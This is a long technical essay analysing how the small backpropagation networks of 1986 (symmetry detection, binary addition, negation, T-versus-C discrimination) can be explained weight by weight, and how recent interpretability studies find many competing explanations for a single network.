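cybertronai leaves open whether training prefers some orders of the three weights over others. It can't, as long as the starting weights are independent draws from the same range and every sweep includes all 64 strings. Relabelling the mirror pairs then turns any training run into an equally likely run with a different order, so all six orders have the same probability. The page also says that both hidden units are at about 0.08 for symmetric strings and between 0.78 and 1.0 for all others. The second range can apply only to the hidden unit that comes on for a given string. The other one has the opposite weights and stays near 0.

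Ten of the 30 runs failed. In four, the network classified every string as asymmetric, which is correct for 56 of the 64 strings, and the other six stopped between 90% and 94% correct. The chapter states that the problem "can always be solved with only two hidden units". If that means every training run succeeded, the reproduction is evidence against it, although its settings differ. In the letter, Rumelhart and colleagues more cautiously say that they found poor local minima only in networks with just enough connections for the task, and that adding a few connections provides ways around them. A symmetry network with two hidden units has the minimum number of connections for its layout, so some failures are to be expected.

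The successful runs took 972 to 2,025 sweeps, with a median of 1,230. The letter's 1,425 sweeps fall within this range, but the agreement means little. With the letter's learning rate and momentum, cybertronai's successful runs needed three to five times as many sweeps. The letter also sums the error over all 64 strings, while the 2026 program reports an average. If the program's weight changes follow that average, the same learning rate produces steps 1/64 as large.

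### Longer strings

Two hidden units are enough for strings of any length, but the weights have to grow with the length. If each additional mirror pair doubles the largest weight and the smallest stays at 3.6, a string of 20 bits needs a largest weight of about 1,840. The two weights of the pair with the largest weights must also balance very precisely, since an error of 0.2% would be about as large as the smallest weight. Minsky and Papert criticized this network in 1988 for the growth of its weights.

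A cleverer choice of ratio cannot avoid this growth. Finding the smallest possible largest weight for $n$ mirror pairs is the distinct subset sums problem, which Paul Erdős dated to 1931 or 1932. If the smallest non-zero sum is 1, the best known lower bound on the largest weight is, for large $n$, approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{2^n}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Steinerberger gives a new proof of this bound. Doubling produces a largest weight of $2^{n-1}$, and the best construction he cites reduces it to about 44% of that value for large $n$. Erdős asked whether the largest weight must be at least a fixed fraction of $2^n$, and nobody has settled the question. Either way, the largest weight grows exponentially with $n$, apart from the relatively small factor $\sqrt{n}$.

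The alternative is to use more hidden units, two for each mirror pair. Each unit then compares only two bits, so no weight needs to be large to tell different strings apart. With logistic units, the small outputs of the hidden units that are off add up as the string gets longer. To keep their sum from growing, the input weights must still grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. A string of 20 bits would then need 20 hidden units, but no weight near 1,840.

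Kilic, Sima and Bruck (2022) study the same trade-off more generally in *On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights*, using the task of checking whether two binary numbers are equal. This becomes the symmetry task when the second number is written backwards. A single linear equation can express equality only with exponentially large weights, but a system of several equations can do so with constant-size weights. They construct such a system with the smallest possible number of equations. In the 1986 network, the two opposed hidden units together test a single equation, which holds when the weighted difference between the halves is zero. The design with two hidden units per pair tests one simple equation for each pair.

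The 1:2:4 solution is elegant partly because the string is short. With three mirror pairs, the largest weight is only four times the smallest, and training can balance the weights well enough.

### Symmetry in two dimensions

In *Learning Symmetry Groups with Hidden Units*, Sejnowski, Kienker and Hinton (1986) trained Boltzmann machines on a larger version of the task. The network had to identify the axis of symmetry of a pattern on a two-dimensional array of binary input units. They concluded that learning had turned the hidden units into detectors of higher-order features, which depend on combinations of inputs.

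That conclusion identifies the kind of evidence a hidden unit supplies, but it is much weaker than the explanation of the six-bit network, which covers all 64 strings and gives the margin for the hardest one. A ten-by-ten array of units has 50 mirror pairs about a vertical axis through its centre. If the weights doubled from one pair to the next to guarantee a non-zero sum for every asymmetric pattern, a hidden unit's largest weight would be 2⁴⁹ times its smallest. A network that only has to choose between a few axes doesn't need this guarantee. Balanced weights of moderate size give zero for every pattern with the right symmetry and rarely give exactly zero for a random pattern without it, so a hidden unit can be useful even if it sometimes fails. Because Boltzmann units switch at random, an explanation of such a network must also include how often its hidden units give the right evidence,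 which can't be determined from the weights of one unit alone.

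## Addition, negation and T versus C: where the explanations become harder

Rumelhart and colleagues printed a trained network that performed binary addition correctly. They described two of its three hidden units, called the conditions for the remaining one "more complex", and admitted that it was difficult to see why the connections always gave the right sum. The printed activities of the hidden units show a simple rule for the remaining unit, and this rule explains much of why the network works.

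### An adder with two carry units

The network receives two two-bit numbers on four input units and must produce their sum, which lies between 0 and 6, on three output units. Each number has its high bit on the left and its low bit on the right. For example, 01 + 11 = 100, or 1 + 3 = 4 in decimal.

As with XOR, Rumelhart and colleagues first drew a minimal network. It has two hidden units, one for each carry, and adds column by column, as people do on paper. The low carry unit comes on when both low bits are on. The high carry unit receives the two high bits and the output of the low carry unit, and comes on when at least two of these three inputs are on. Most connections have a weight of +1.

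The low bit of the sum is the XOR of the two low input bits. The low carry unit turns this output off when both input bits are on, as the hidden unit does in the hand-built XOR network. The middle bit should be on when an odd number of the two high input bits and the low carry unit are on. The middle output unit receives +1 from each of these three and −2 from the high carry unit. If one of the three is on, the total is 1 and the output comes on. If two are on, the high carry unit also comes on, so the total is 2 − 2 = 0 and the output stays off. If all three are on, the total is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output comes on. The highest bit of the sum copies the high carry unit.

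The design extends to longer numbers. Adding two $m$-bit numbers takes $2m$ input units, $m$ hidden units and $m+1$ output units. The weights do not grow with $m$, but each carry unit depends on the one before it, so the hidden units form a chain.

### Why about half the runs gave 3 + 3 = 4

Addition was the only task that reliably led training into what the chapter calls local minima. The networks had two hidden units, and every input could connect to every hidden and output unit. One hidden unit could also send its output to the other, but could not receive output from it, because the learning procedure did not allow loops.

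In some runs, training found essentially the minimal network. In about half, the network solved every sum except 11 + 11, for which it gave 100 instead of 110. Rumelhart and colleagues attribute this error to the order of learning. The network needs one hidden unit to solve the XOR for the low bit. It learns the middle bit later, because that bit depends on the carry from the low column, so the middle bit has no influence on which hidden unit is used for the low bit. If that unit is the one that receives the connection between the two hidden units, the other has no access to the low carry.

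The hidden units in the addition network had different connections available, so it mattered which unit learned which function, unlike in most of the other tasks. Adding a spare third hidden unit removed this problem, and Rumelhart and colleagues report that such networks always learned to add two-bit numbers. They thought longer numbers might need two or three spare units.

cybertronai's *Binary addition (two 2-bit numbers)* solved the task in 3 of 50 runs with three hidden units and in none of 50 with two. These failure rates are not comparable with this, because its networks have no direct connections and no connection between hidden units. Two on/off hidden units have only four states, so without graded values such a network cannot produce all seven possible sums, whichever unit learns the carry.

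### The unexplained hidden unit

The printed network with three hidden units reached its solution after 3,020 presentations of each pattern, with a learning rate of 0.5. According to *Learning Internal Representations*, one hidden unit comes on when the sum is less than two, and another when both low bits are off. The chapter also lists the states of all three units for each of the 16 input patterns. Grouped by sum, they are as follows:

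| Sum | Patterns | "Sum below two" unit | Unexplained unit | "Low bits off" unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | on | on | on | 000 |
| 1 | 2 | on | on | off | 001 |
| 2 | 3 | off | on | off for 01 + 01, otherwise on | 010 |
| 3 | 4 | off | on | off | 011 |
| 4 | 3 | off | off | on for 10 + 10, otherwise off | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | off | off | off | 101 |
| 6 | 1 | off | off | off | 110 |

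The unexplained unit is on for all ten patterns with a sum below four and off for the other six. The chapter doesn't state this rule, but all 16 printed codes fit it. The unit is therefore on exactly when the high carry unit in the minimal network is off. A single unit can compute this rule directly from the inputs with weights of −2 from each high bit, −1 from each low bit and a bias of +3.5. In the trained network, the hidden units could also connect to each other, which may have made the rule hard to recognise from the incoming weights.

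The highest bit of the sum is on when this unit is off. The low bit works as in the trained XOR network, with the "low bits off" unit as its hidden unit.

The middle bit is the hard one, since it must be on for sums of 2, 3 and 6. One can work out much of how the network does this from the codes alone, assuming that the hidden units are close enough to 0 or 1 to count as off or on:

1. All three hidden units are off for 01 + 11, 10 + 11, 11 + 01, 11 + 10 and 11 + 11, so they contribute the same to the middle output in all five cases. Only 11 + 11 needs the middle bit, and each of the other four patterns has exactly one input fewer. Each of the four direct connections to the middle output must therefore be positive, and without help from the hidden units the output comes on only when all four inputs are on.
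2. For sums of 2 and 3, at most two inputs are on, but the middle output must still come on. The "sum below two" unit is off for these patterns, and so, for five of the seven, is the "low bits off" unit. For the remaining two, 00 + 10 and 10 + 00, the "low bits off" unit is on, but it is also on for 10 + 10, where one more input is on and the output still stays off. So the "sum below four" unit must supply the missing push.
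3. For sums of 0 and 1, the "sum below four" unit is also on, but fewer or weaker inputs support it. The "sum below two" unit may help to keep the output off, though it isn't strictly needed.

A set of hand-chosen weights shows that this is enough. Give the middle output weights of 2 from each high bit, 1 from each low bit, 4 from the "sum below four" unit and 0 from the other two hidden units, with a bias of −5.5. If $s$ is the sum of the two numbers, the direct connections contribute exactly $s$, and the net input, bias included, is

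| Sum $s$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net input of middle output | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The middle output is on for 2, 3 and 6, as required. Multiplying these weights and the bias by 4.4 gives outputs of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

With these weights, the network adds up the values of all the bits at once rather than column by column. It subtracts 4 if the total is at least 4, then turns the middle bit on if at least 2 remains. None of the three hidden units in the trained network signals the low carry, which the minimal network depends on.

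If this reading is correct, cutting the connection from the "sum below four" unit to the middle output should make the middle bit wrong for the seven patterns with a sum of 2 or 3 and leave it correct for the other nine. This prediction doesn't depend on the hand-chosen weights. However, as with parity, the rounded codes don't show the margins. The trained network may also use its "sum below two" unit for the middle bit, although a solution exists that doesn't.

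### A solution that the failed runs missed

If the "sum below two" unit is not needed, two hidden units are enough, and neither needs input from the other. One handles the XOR of the low bits, and the other turns on when the sum is below four, which it can determine from the inputs. This solution works whichever hidden unit handles the XOR. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that a hidden unit without access to the carry "cannot finally solve the problem". Their account explains why training could not reach the minimal network in those runs, but it does not explain why training missed this two-unit alternative.

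The omission is surprising because training found the same test elsewhere in the network. In a footnote, the chapter says that networks always learned the highest output bit first, and always through direct connections from the inputs. That bit is on when the sum is at least four, so the direct connections to it would also serve as incoming weights for the second hidden unit. (The footnote describes the bit as on whenever three or more inputs are on. This is true but incomplete, because 10 + 10 = 100 has only two.)

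*Learning Internal Representations* does not print the weights of a failed adder, so it is an open question whether these runs had reached true local minima or, like the failed XOR network, very gentle slopes.

The two ways of adding also scale differently. Column-by-column addition keeps the weights at 1 and 2 but needs a chain of carries. Adding up the values of all the bits needs weights that double with each additional digit, as in the symmetry network.

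### Negation as three copies of XOR

In the negation task, the network receives three ordinary bits and a negation bit. When the negation bit is off, the three outputs should copy the ordinary bits. When it is on, the outputs should invert those bits, so 101 becomes 010. The network must learn which of its four inputs is the negation bit.

Each output is therefore the XOR of one ordinary bit and the negation bit. The trained network had three hidden units, and every input could connect to every hidden and output unit. It solved the task in fewer than 5,000 passes through the patterns at a learning rate of 0.25. Rumelhart and colleagues report that all the weights went to zero except those needed for three separate XOR networks, each with one hidden unit and two direct connections.

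The network is easy to explain mostly because many of its weights are zero. It had 33 possible connections apart from biases, and three such XOR networks use 15 of them. Because each output depends on only two inputs, a reader can check it with four cases instead of 16 and ignore the other two outputs.

If an irrelevant input affected an output, that output would vary between patterns with the same target. This would increase the error, so training tends to remove the extra connections. The effect is weaker for connections into a saturated hidden unit, where a small weight makes little difference. Training by small steps also rarely produces a weight of exactly zero, so the printed drawing presumably leaves out some very small weights.

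The three copies are not identical. For two of the ordinary bits, the hidden unit comes on when neither that bit nor the negation bit is on, as in the trained XOR network. For the third, it comes on when both are on, as in the hand-built one. This reverses the signs of the direct connections. The negation bit's direct connections push two of the outputs down and the other one up, although it has the same role in all three. Someone who looked only at the negation unit's outgoing weights might conclude that it treats one output differently, but the difference disappears once the hidden units are included. (The caption of the 1985 drawing places the negation unit on the right. The 1986 printing corrects this to the left, which agrees with the text.)

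The direct connections matter a lot here. cybertronai's *Negation* trained networks without them, and 27 of 30 runs succeeded with six hidden units, but none succeeded with three. The page does not show whether a solution with three exists.

A solution to the negation problem with three hidden units and no direct connections would have to use graded values. Three units that are fully on or off have only eight states, and the task has eight different answers, so any two inputs that share an answer must also share a state. These two inputs are always complete opposites. For example, 101 with the negation bit off and 010 with it on both require the answer 101. Each hidden unit would therefore have to be in the same state for every input and its opposite. But flipping all the inputs turns every active connection off and every inactive one on, so a unit's net inputs for two opposites have the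 same sum for every pair. If the unit is on for both inputs in a pair, that sum is positive, and if it is off for both, the sum is negative or zero. The sum can't be both, so the unit would be always on or always off, which would make it useless.

### Telling a T from a C

In the last of these tasks, the network must tell a block letter T from a block letter C, in any position and any of four rotations. Each letter consists of five squares. The T is a bar of three squares with a stem of two, and the C is a bar of three with one square attached at each end, on the same side. Moving one square can turn a T into a C.

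The distances between pairs of squares do not distinguish a T from a C. Both letters have four pairs of adjacent squares, two pairs that touch diagonally, two pairs separated by one square in a straight line, and two pairs a knight's move apart. Telling them apart requires looking at groups of three squares. The T, for instance, contains two straight rows of three, and the C only one. This is why Minsky and Papert called the task one of order three.

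Rumelhart and colleagues used a different layout for this network. The input units and hidden units each form a grid. Each hidden unit receives input only from a 3×3 patch of the input grid, its receptive field, and neighbouring fields overlap. All the hidden units have the same incoming weights and feed a single output unit, which should be on for a T and off for a C.

To keep the weights the same, the program added together the changes that the learning rule prescribed for each hidden unit and applied the total to all of them. The hidden layer therefore consists of copies of one detector, and anything learned in one place applies everywhere. Since position makes no difference, training needed only eight patterns, the two letters in four orientations. Kunihiko Fukushima had used a similar procedure in 1980 in his neocognitron, an earlier network for recognising patterns. Later convolutional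 networks, which process images, share weights in the same way.

This layout also makes the network easier to explain. A reader has only nine incoming weights and one bias to interpret, however large the grid is. Different runs produced different detectors, and Rumelhart and colleagues printed four of them:

| Detector | Incoming weights or behaviour | Response to a T | Response to a C |
|---|---|---|---|
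| Centre-surround | +2 in the centre, −1 in the eight squares around it | one hidden unit receives +1 | no hidden unit receives more than 0 |
| Vertical bar | +1 in the middle column, −1 in the two side columns | one hidden unit receives +2 | no hidden unit receives more than +1 |
| Diagonal bar | responds to diagonal arrangements | five hidden units come on | three hidden units come on |
| Compactness | −2 everywhere, with a positive bias | 21 hidden units turn off | 20 hidden units turn off |

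The numbers give the ratios of the weights. The actual values could be larger or smaller.

The centre-surround detector detects the end of the T's stem. When the last square of the stem is at the centre of a receptive field, only one other square of the T falls inside that field, so the unit receives 2 − 1 = 1. When an end square of the C or of the T's bar is at the centre, at least two other squares fall inside the field, so the unit receives 0 or less. With a suitable bias, exactly one hidden unit turns on for a T and none for a C.

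The vertical bar detector responds to a T differently depending on how the letter is turned. If the bar of the T is vertical, its three squares fill the middle column of one field and the adjoining stem square falls in a side column, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. If the stem is vertical, its two squares fall in the middle column of a field that the bar does not reach, which also gives 2. A C never gives a hidden unit more than 1. If its bar is vertical and fills the middle column, the two attached squares fall in a side column, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. If its bar is horizontal, one end of the bar and the square attached to it can share the middle column, but the bar's middle square then falls in a side column, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. The diagonal detector gives a less clear signal, since both letters activate some hidden units and the output depends on how many are active.

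### Twenty-one units against twenty

The compactness detector was the most common result. Its hidden units are on by default, and any square of a letter inside a unit's receptive field turns it off. A T touches 21 fields and a C touches 20, so the hidden layer's total activity is slightly lower for a T.

Counting confirms these numbers. An upright T touches three rows of five fields and two rows of three, for a total of 21. A C touches a five-by-four rectangle of fields, for a total of 20, because its two attached squares are close enough together that their fields fill the gap between them.

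The explanation also depends on the shape of the logistic curve. Each letter has five squares, and each square lies in nine receptive fields, so both letters produce 45 overlaps between a square and a field. If every overlap lowered a hidden unit's output by the same amount, both letters would lower the total equally, and the network could not tell them apart. The network can distinguish them because a unit that is already off can't be turned off again, and the C's overlaps are concentrated on fewer units, so the C turns off fewer units than the T.

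Even so, the hidden layer's total output differs only slightly between a T and a C. Suppose that the layer has 100 units with illustrative biases of +3 and incoming weights of −6, and that the letter lies well inside the grid. Their outputs add up to about 75.7 for a T and 76.5 for a C. To turn this difference into outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the output unit needs a weight of about −5.4 from each hidden unit and a bias of about 413.

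Removing one hidden unit affects the compactness and centre-surround solutions differently. With the centre-surround detector, the loss affects only a T whose stem ends in the middle of that unit's field. With the compactness detector, the output unit's net input rises by about 5.2, so the network mistakes a C for a T wherever the C does not touch the missing unit's field. Rumelhart and colleagues call the compactness solution a truly distributed representation. No single hidden unit carries any information about which letter is present, yet the nine weights are identical and the solution can be explained in one sentence.

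All four networks solve the same eight patterns, each after roughly 5,000 to 10,000 presentations, so a network's answers alone do not show which detector it uses. Each network has a readable explanation that is false of the other three. The chapter does not report how many runs it is based on or how often the three less common detectors appeared.

cybertronai's *T-C discrimination* also found several kinds of detector, in ten runs that all succeeded. A classification rule labelled 30% of the detectors as bars and 28% as centre-surround or its reverse, and left 30% as "mixed". But each of these networks combines four detectors, and the page uses "compactness" for weights concentrated in a 2×2 block, not for a field that is inhibitory throughout. Its figure of 12% for that label therefore has no bearing on how common the chapter's compactness detector is.

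### Why so many hidden units are on by default

Rumelhart and colleagues noticed that inhibitory connections predominated in all their simulations. They suggested that this starts early in training, when the random weights are as likely to push the output in the wrong direction as in the right one. The error is then lowest if the output unit stays near 0.5, which the network can achieve by turning off the hidden units that feed it. Negative connections from the inputs to the hidden units can do this. Later in training, some of these connections become positive, but most stay negative. Many hidden units end up on by default, and the input turns them off.

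This would account for several of the "mirror images" in the chapter. The hidden unit of the trained XOR network comes on when both inputs are off, the parity network counts zeros, and all three hidden units of the adder come on for small sums or missing bits. The symmetry network is an exception, because its task requires each hidden unit to have three positive and three negative incoming weights.

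The suggestion is plausible, but the chapter doesn't support it with measurements of the weights during training. The output can also stay near 0.5 because the weights from the hidden units to the output are small, even if the hidden units aren't turned off. Recording the signs of the incoming weights throughout many runs would show whether the early phase of inhibition occurs and whether the final weights preserve it.

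## What made these networks explicable, and how secure the explanations are

The 1986 tasks differ in size and in how completely anyone can explain the networks trained on them. In the table, "adjustable numbers" means weights and biases together. The last column shows whether training usually ends at the textbook solution, meaning the clean one printed in 1986.

| Task | Input patterns | Hidden units | Adjustable numbers | Hidden units saturated | Textbook solution usual |
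|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with direct connections | 4 | 1 | 7 | yes | yes, though the detected pattern can vary |
| Four-bit parity | 16 | 4 | 25 | yes, in the rounded codes | no |
| 8-3-8 encoder | 8 | 3 | 59 | no, four of the eight codes contain 0.5 | binary codes are common, but the printed code is not binary |
| Symmetry | 64 | 2 | 17 | partly, both units are at 0.25 for symmetric strings | yes |
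| Addition, three hidden units | 16 | 3 | up to 42 | yes, in the printed codes | unknown |
| Negation | 16 | 3 | 39 | probably | unknown |
| T versus C | 8 | copies of one detector | 10 in the detector | depends on the detector | several solutions |

The last column's entries for parity, the encoder and symmetry rely on Sutro Group's 2026 runs, which used different set-ups from the original ones.

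The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. The encoder has the most parameters, yet a single geometric condition explains its code. The four-bit parity network from 2026 has 25, and the available explanation of it is only rough.

### What each condition contributes

No task has more than 64 inputs, so a reader can check them all. Doing so confirms the last step of an explanation, that the hidden units together give the right answer in every case. The reader can also derive exact predictions from a claim about a hidden unit and test them, such as the 28 strings that the symmetry network gets wrong without its right hidden unit. But checking every input doesn't help anyone find the explanation.

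Knowing the correct function in advance helps a reader explain what the hidden units do. The adder's unexplained hidden unit is on when the sum is below four. This is easy to see once someone sorts the 16 patterns by their sum, but a reader who didn't know that the network adds would have little reason to sort them that way. Prior knowledge can also mislead. A reader who knows the hand-drawn adder will look for a low carry unit in the trained one, which has none.

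Having few hidden units restricts what each one can do, and spare units loosen that restriction, which makes individual weights less informative. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their weights to the output affects the network's behavior. A total of −8.8 could consist of −4 and −4.8, or of +10 and −18.8. In the second case, a reader would report that one unit turns the output on and the other turns it off, which is true of each connection but doesn't explain how the network works.

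*Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) restates a known theorem about networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, none of them redundant. If two such networks give the same output for every real-valued input, they have the same number of hidden units, and their weights can differ only in the order and signs of those units. The theorem extends to logistic units because tanh is the logistic function rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Reversing the sign of a logistic unit means negating its bias and all its weights, then adding its old outgoing weight to the bias of the output unit. The symmetry network therefore has eight equivalent versions, from two orders of its hidden units and four choices of sign.

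The symmetry network avoids redundancy only because its hidden biases are −1.1. If they were 0, the outputs of the two opposed units would add up to 1 for every string, so the second unit would add no information.

The theorem applies only to networks that agree on all real inputs, and a task with a finite list of patterns constrains a network much less. The XOR network has seven adjustable parameters and must match only four target values, which leaves a three-dimensional family of exact solutions. In general, these solutions give different outputs for inputs outside the task, such as (0.5, 0.5).

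When the hidden units are saturated, a reader can replace the network with a truth table. Three such units have at most eight joint states, so the reader can check each output unit state by state. The encoder does not meet this saturation condition, and the symmetry network meets it only partly. Both can still be explained, but the explanations must use the hidden units' actual values.

In a network with one hidden layer, a hidden unit's behaviour follows from the inputs, and it affects each output unit through a single weight. But if one hidden unit of the adder feeds another, the second unit's weights from the inputs no longer determine on their own when it comes on. The network that passes four patterns through a single hidden unit has two hidden layers, but it remains readable because everything in the second layer depends on one number, the activation of that single unit.

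The symmetry of a task can appear in the weights as repeated numbers. Swapping the two inputs doesn't affect XOR, and in the printed network both inputs have the same weights, which reduces seven numbers to five. The symmetry network's 17 numbers reduce to about six: three sizes of input weight, and one value each for the hidden biases, the weights to the output and the output bias. The encoder task is also unchanged if its inputs and outputs are renumbered together, but its weights can't show this symmetry because every input needs a different code.

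The parity networks suggest that this condition matters a lot. The four-bit network of 2026 has the same task, layout and number of hidden units as the one from 1985, but two of its hidden units respond to particular patterns instead of counting. A symmetric task allows symmetric weights but doesn't guarantee them. Without them, even a very small network with a known function may have no short explanation.

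### How the authors chose what to print

Rumelhart and colleagues describe the XOR network as one of their solutions and the adder as one of their runs, and they call the whole set "a sample of our results". They mention only in passing that they also trained networks to multiply binary digits and to play tic-tac-toe.

Human analysis contributed to some of the clean solutions. When a network left some of its hidden units unused, analysing it often led the authors to a better solution with fewer units. They don't say which of the printed networks were found this way, but in any that were, the number of hidden units was partly the result of analysing earlier networks.

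At the end of the chapter's discussion of the adder, the authors admit that it is "much more often the case" that hidden units have no ready interpretation, especially when a network has more than the minimum number of them. They attribute this to training, which has very little tendency to give a single unit a meaning of its own. The information usually lies in the pattern of activity over all the hidden units. By this account, most of the networks whose hidden units they explain one by one are exceptions.

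Rumelhart and colleagues adjusted the training of one network, the family-relationships network in the *Nature* letter, explicitly to make its weights easier to interpret. They shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change. A weight stays large under this procedure only if it keeps reducing the error, so its final size indicates how useful it is.

Choosing which networks to print weakens conclusions about what training usually produces, but readers can still check the explanation of each printed network against its weights.

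### Thousands of readings of one XOR network

More than one explanation may fit even a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover algorithms from the internals of trained networks. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. It has 18 connections and 25 adjustable numbers, compared with five and seven in the 1985 network.

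They searched for explanations in two ways. First, they ran every possible subnetwork, or circuit, on its own and kept those that still computed XOR. They then tried to label every unit in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by drawing a boundary between the activities that count as 0 and those that count as 1. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, about 45,500 in all.

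The second search started from algorithms. Méloux and colleagues wrote XOR as a formula with intermediate steps and looked for units that could hold the results of those steps. To test a candidate, they recorded the units' activity for one input and inserted it while the network was processing a different input. The match was perfect if the output always changed as the formula predicted. They tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

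The counts rose steeply with network width. In that experiment, no network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one perfect match. The researchers also found several readings in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so training is not the sole cause.

Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason a network can have many readings. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same width on several gates at once, the number of readings fell until there were four gates and then levelled off. The 1985 XOR network fits this pattern because it has no spare connections. Of the 32 subsets of its five connections, only the full set computes XOR if the biases stay in place, so the search that found 85 circuits in the larger network would find one here. In the symmetry network, cutting any one of the 14 connections makes some answers wrong.

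### Where the competing labels come from

Even if everyone agrees on the circuit, its units can have several labels. Méloux and colleagues list 24 labellings of a single circuit from another XOR network, but these come from only six ways of drawing the boundaries between 0 and 1, with four labellings for each.

Those four labellings differ only in how a gate would respond to combinations of states that none of the four inputs produces. For example, two units, A and B, feed the output unit, which is "not A" in one labelling and "B and not A" in another. These gates disagree only when A and B are both off, which never happens under these labels.

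The six sets of boundaries exist because the units have more than two levels of activity. One unit in the first layer is most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. It counts as on only when both inputs are off if the boundary is 0.321, and as off only when both are on if the boundary is −0.003. Neither label captures all three levels, and describing the levels directly would remove the need to choose a boundary. This analysis covers one listed circuit, and the thousands of other labellings may have further causes.

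The hidden unit of the 1985 XOR network allows the same relabelling. Its output is 0.90 when both inputs are off, about 0.015 when one is on and about 0.00003 when both are on. If outputs above 0.5 count as on, the unit detects 00, but with a threshold of 0.001 it is off only for 11. The weights show that the distinction between 00 and the other inputs is the one that matters, because the step from 0.90 to 0.015 changes the output unit's net input by 8.3, whereas the step from 0.015 to 0.00003 changes it by only 0.14. The second step also raises the network's output for 11, although the correct answer is 0.

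Reversing the sign of the hidden unit gives an alternative that passes this test. The unit then has weights of +6.4 from both inputs, a bias of −2.2 and a weight of +9.4 to the output unit, whose bias becomes −3.1. This network produces exactly the same outputs as the original, but its output unit is off by default, and the hidden unit turns it on when at least one input is on. "On by default" therefore describes how a particular network produces its answers, and no test of inputs and outputs could establish it. The two accounts don't conflict, since simple arithmetic converts one into the other.

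### Follow-ups on language models

Researchers still disagree about whether different circuits amount to different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that requires copying part of a sequence, varying how common the sequence's words and word fragments were. The circuits had different connections, but circuits extracted using rare fragments also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers suggest that the extraction procedure picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

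Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a more pessimistic result by varying the analysis. He extracted circuits from GPT-2 small, an early language model, using many combinations of published settings, and turned each circuit into a standard summary claim. The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs of combinations. The two most common claims contradicted each other, since one attributed the behaviour to early layers and the other to late layers. The circuits were also not functionally interchangeable. Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. When size was held fixed and left out of the claims, 27% of pairs differed.

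These results are compatible, because repeated runs of one procedure may find equivalent circuits even if different procedures find circuits that do different things. Mahale's study covers one model and one task, so it doesn't show how often changing the procedure changes what the circuit does.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose groups of 12 units in small language models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Overwriting a group's activity with values from a related question often changed the model's answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba" in a question about *The Lion King*. This worked for 28 combinations of model and question. In 17 of them, at least two subsets with no units in common could each change the preferred answer.

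In another of his experiments, setting 12 hidden units to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, but giving them values from other questions changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so they acted more like a bias than a source of information about the question. Cutting a unit's connection can mislead in the same way as setting the unit to zero, because it also removes the unit's constant contribution. In the symmetry network, the right hidden unit is at 0.25 for symmetric strings. Holding it at that value produces the same 28 errors as cutting its connection, so the earlier reading holds under this stricter test.

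### What the 2025 study takes from the 1986 explanations

The problem of competing circuits arises when an explanation covers only a selected part of a network. The explanations of the printed XOR and symmetry networks instead account for every weight. Méloux and colleagues see promise in a similar requirement from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model correctly describes a more complex one. The theory requires an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough to single out one explanation.

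Their results are a more serious challenge to explanations that use only rounded hidden activities. The adder's codes don't show whether the middle output relies on the "sum below two" unit, and the parity codes don't show how much each hidden unit matters. In such cases, two explanations can be identical on when every hidden unit comes on but differ on which connections produce the answer. Choosing between them requires looking at the weights or experimenting on the connections.

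## Why unit-by-unit reading did not carry over to larger networks

Rumelhart and colleagues warned that spare hidden units make a network hard to interpret, and their warning applies to almost every network trained since. Spare units make training faster and more reliable, as Chauvin's XOR runs and the repaired adder showed in 1985, so anyone building a network for practical use includes plenty of them.

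Spare units are only one obstacle to reading larger networks unit by unit. Readers also can't list all the inputs, often don't know what function the network computes, and find that a single unit helps represent several unrelated things. These obstacles are easy to confuse because large networks usually have all of them at once, but they have different remedies.

### The objection of 1988

Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue. According to Yuxi Liu's summary of the mathematics, *reading perceptron book*, they felt that people had missed the book's lesson and that history was repeating itself. In the epilogue they calculated that the chapter's symmetry network had needed 77,312 trials, 1,208 for each of 64 strings. They asked whether this number would grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and what would happen with 100 inputs. One pass through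 all 100-bit strings would take about 10³⁰ trials.

They also objected to the growth of the symmetry network's weights, a concern that goes back to the first edition. Many of its proofs concern hidden units called masks, each of which comes on only when every input in a particular set is on. Suppose a network of masks has to compute parity, with an output of 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones. Since parity treats all inputs alike, masks of the same size can share a weight, so let $b_i$ be the weight of every mask with $i$ inputs. When $n$ inputs are on, $\binom{n}{i}$ masks of size $i$ are on, and the output is

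$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,b_i$$

One active input requires $b_1=1$. Two active inputs require $2b_1+b_2=0$, so $b_2=-2$. The next weights are 4, −8 and so on, doubling in magnitude each time. Minsky and Papert proved that no choice of weights avoids this growth if the outputs for odd and even counts must stay at least 1 apart. With 20 inputs, the largest weight has magnitude 524,288.

The counting scheme for parity needs only 20 hidden units for the same task, and all its connections have weights of +1 or −1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each hidden unit in the scheme responds to a count, which a mask cannot do. The growth therefore comes partly from the kind of hidden units available to the network.

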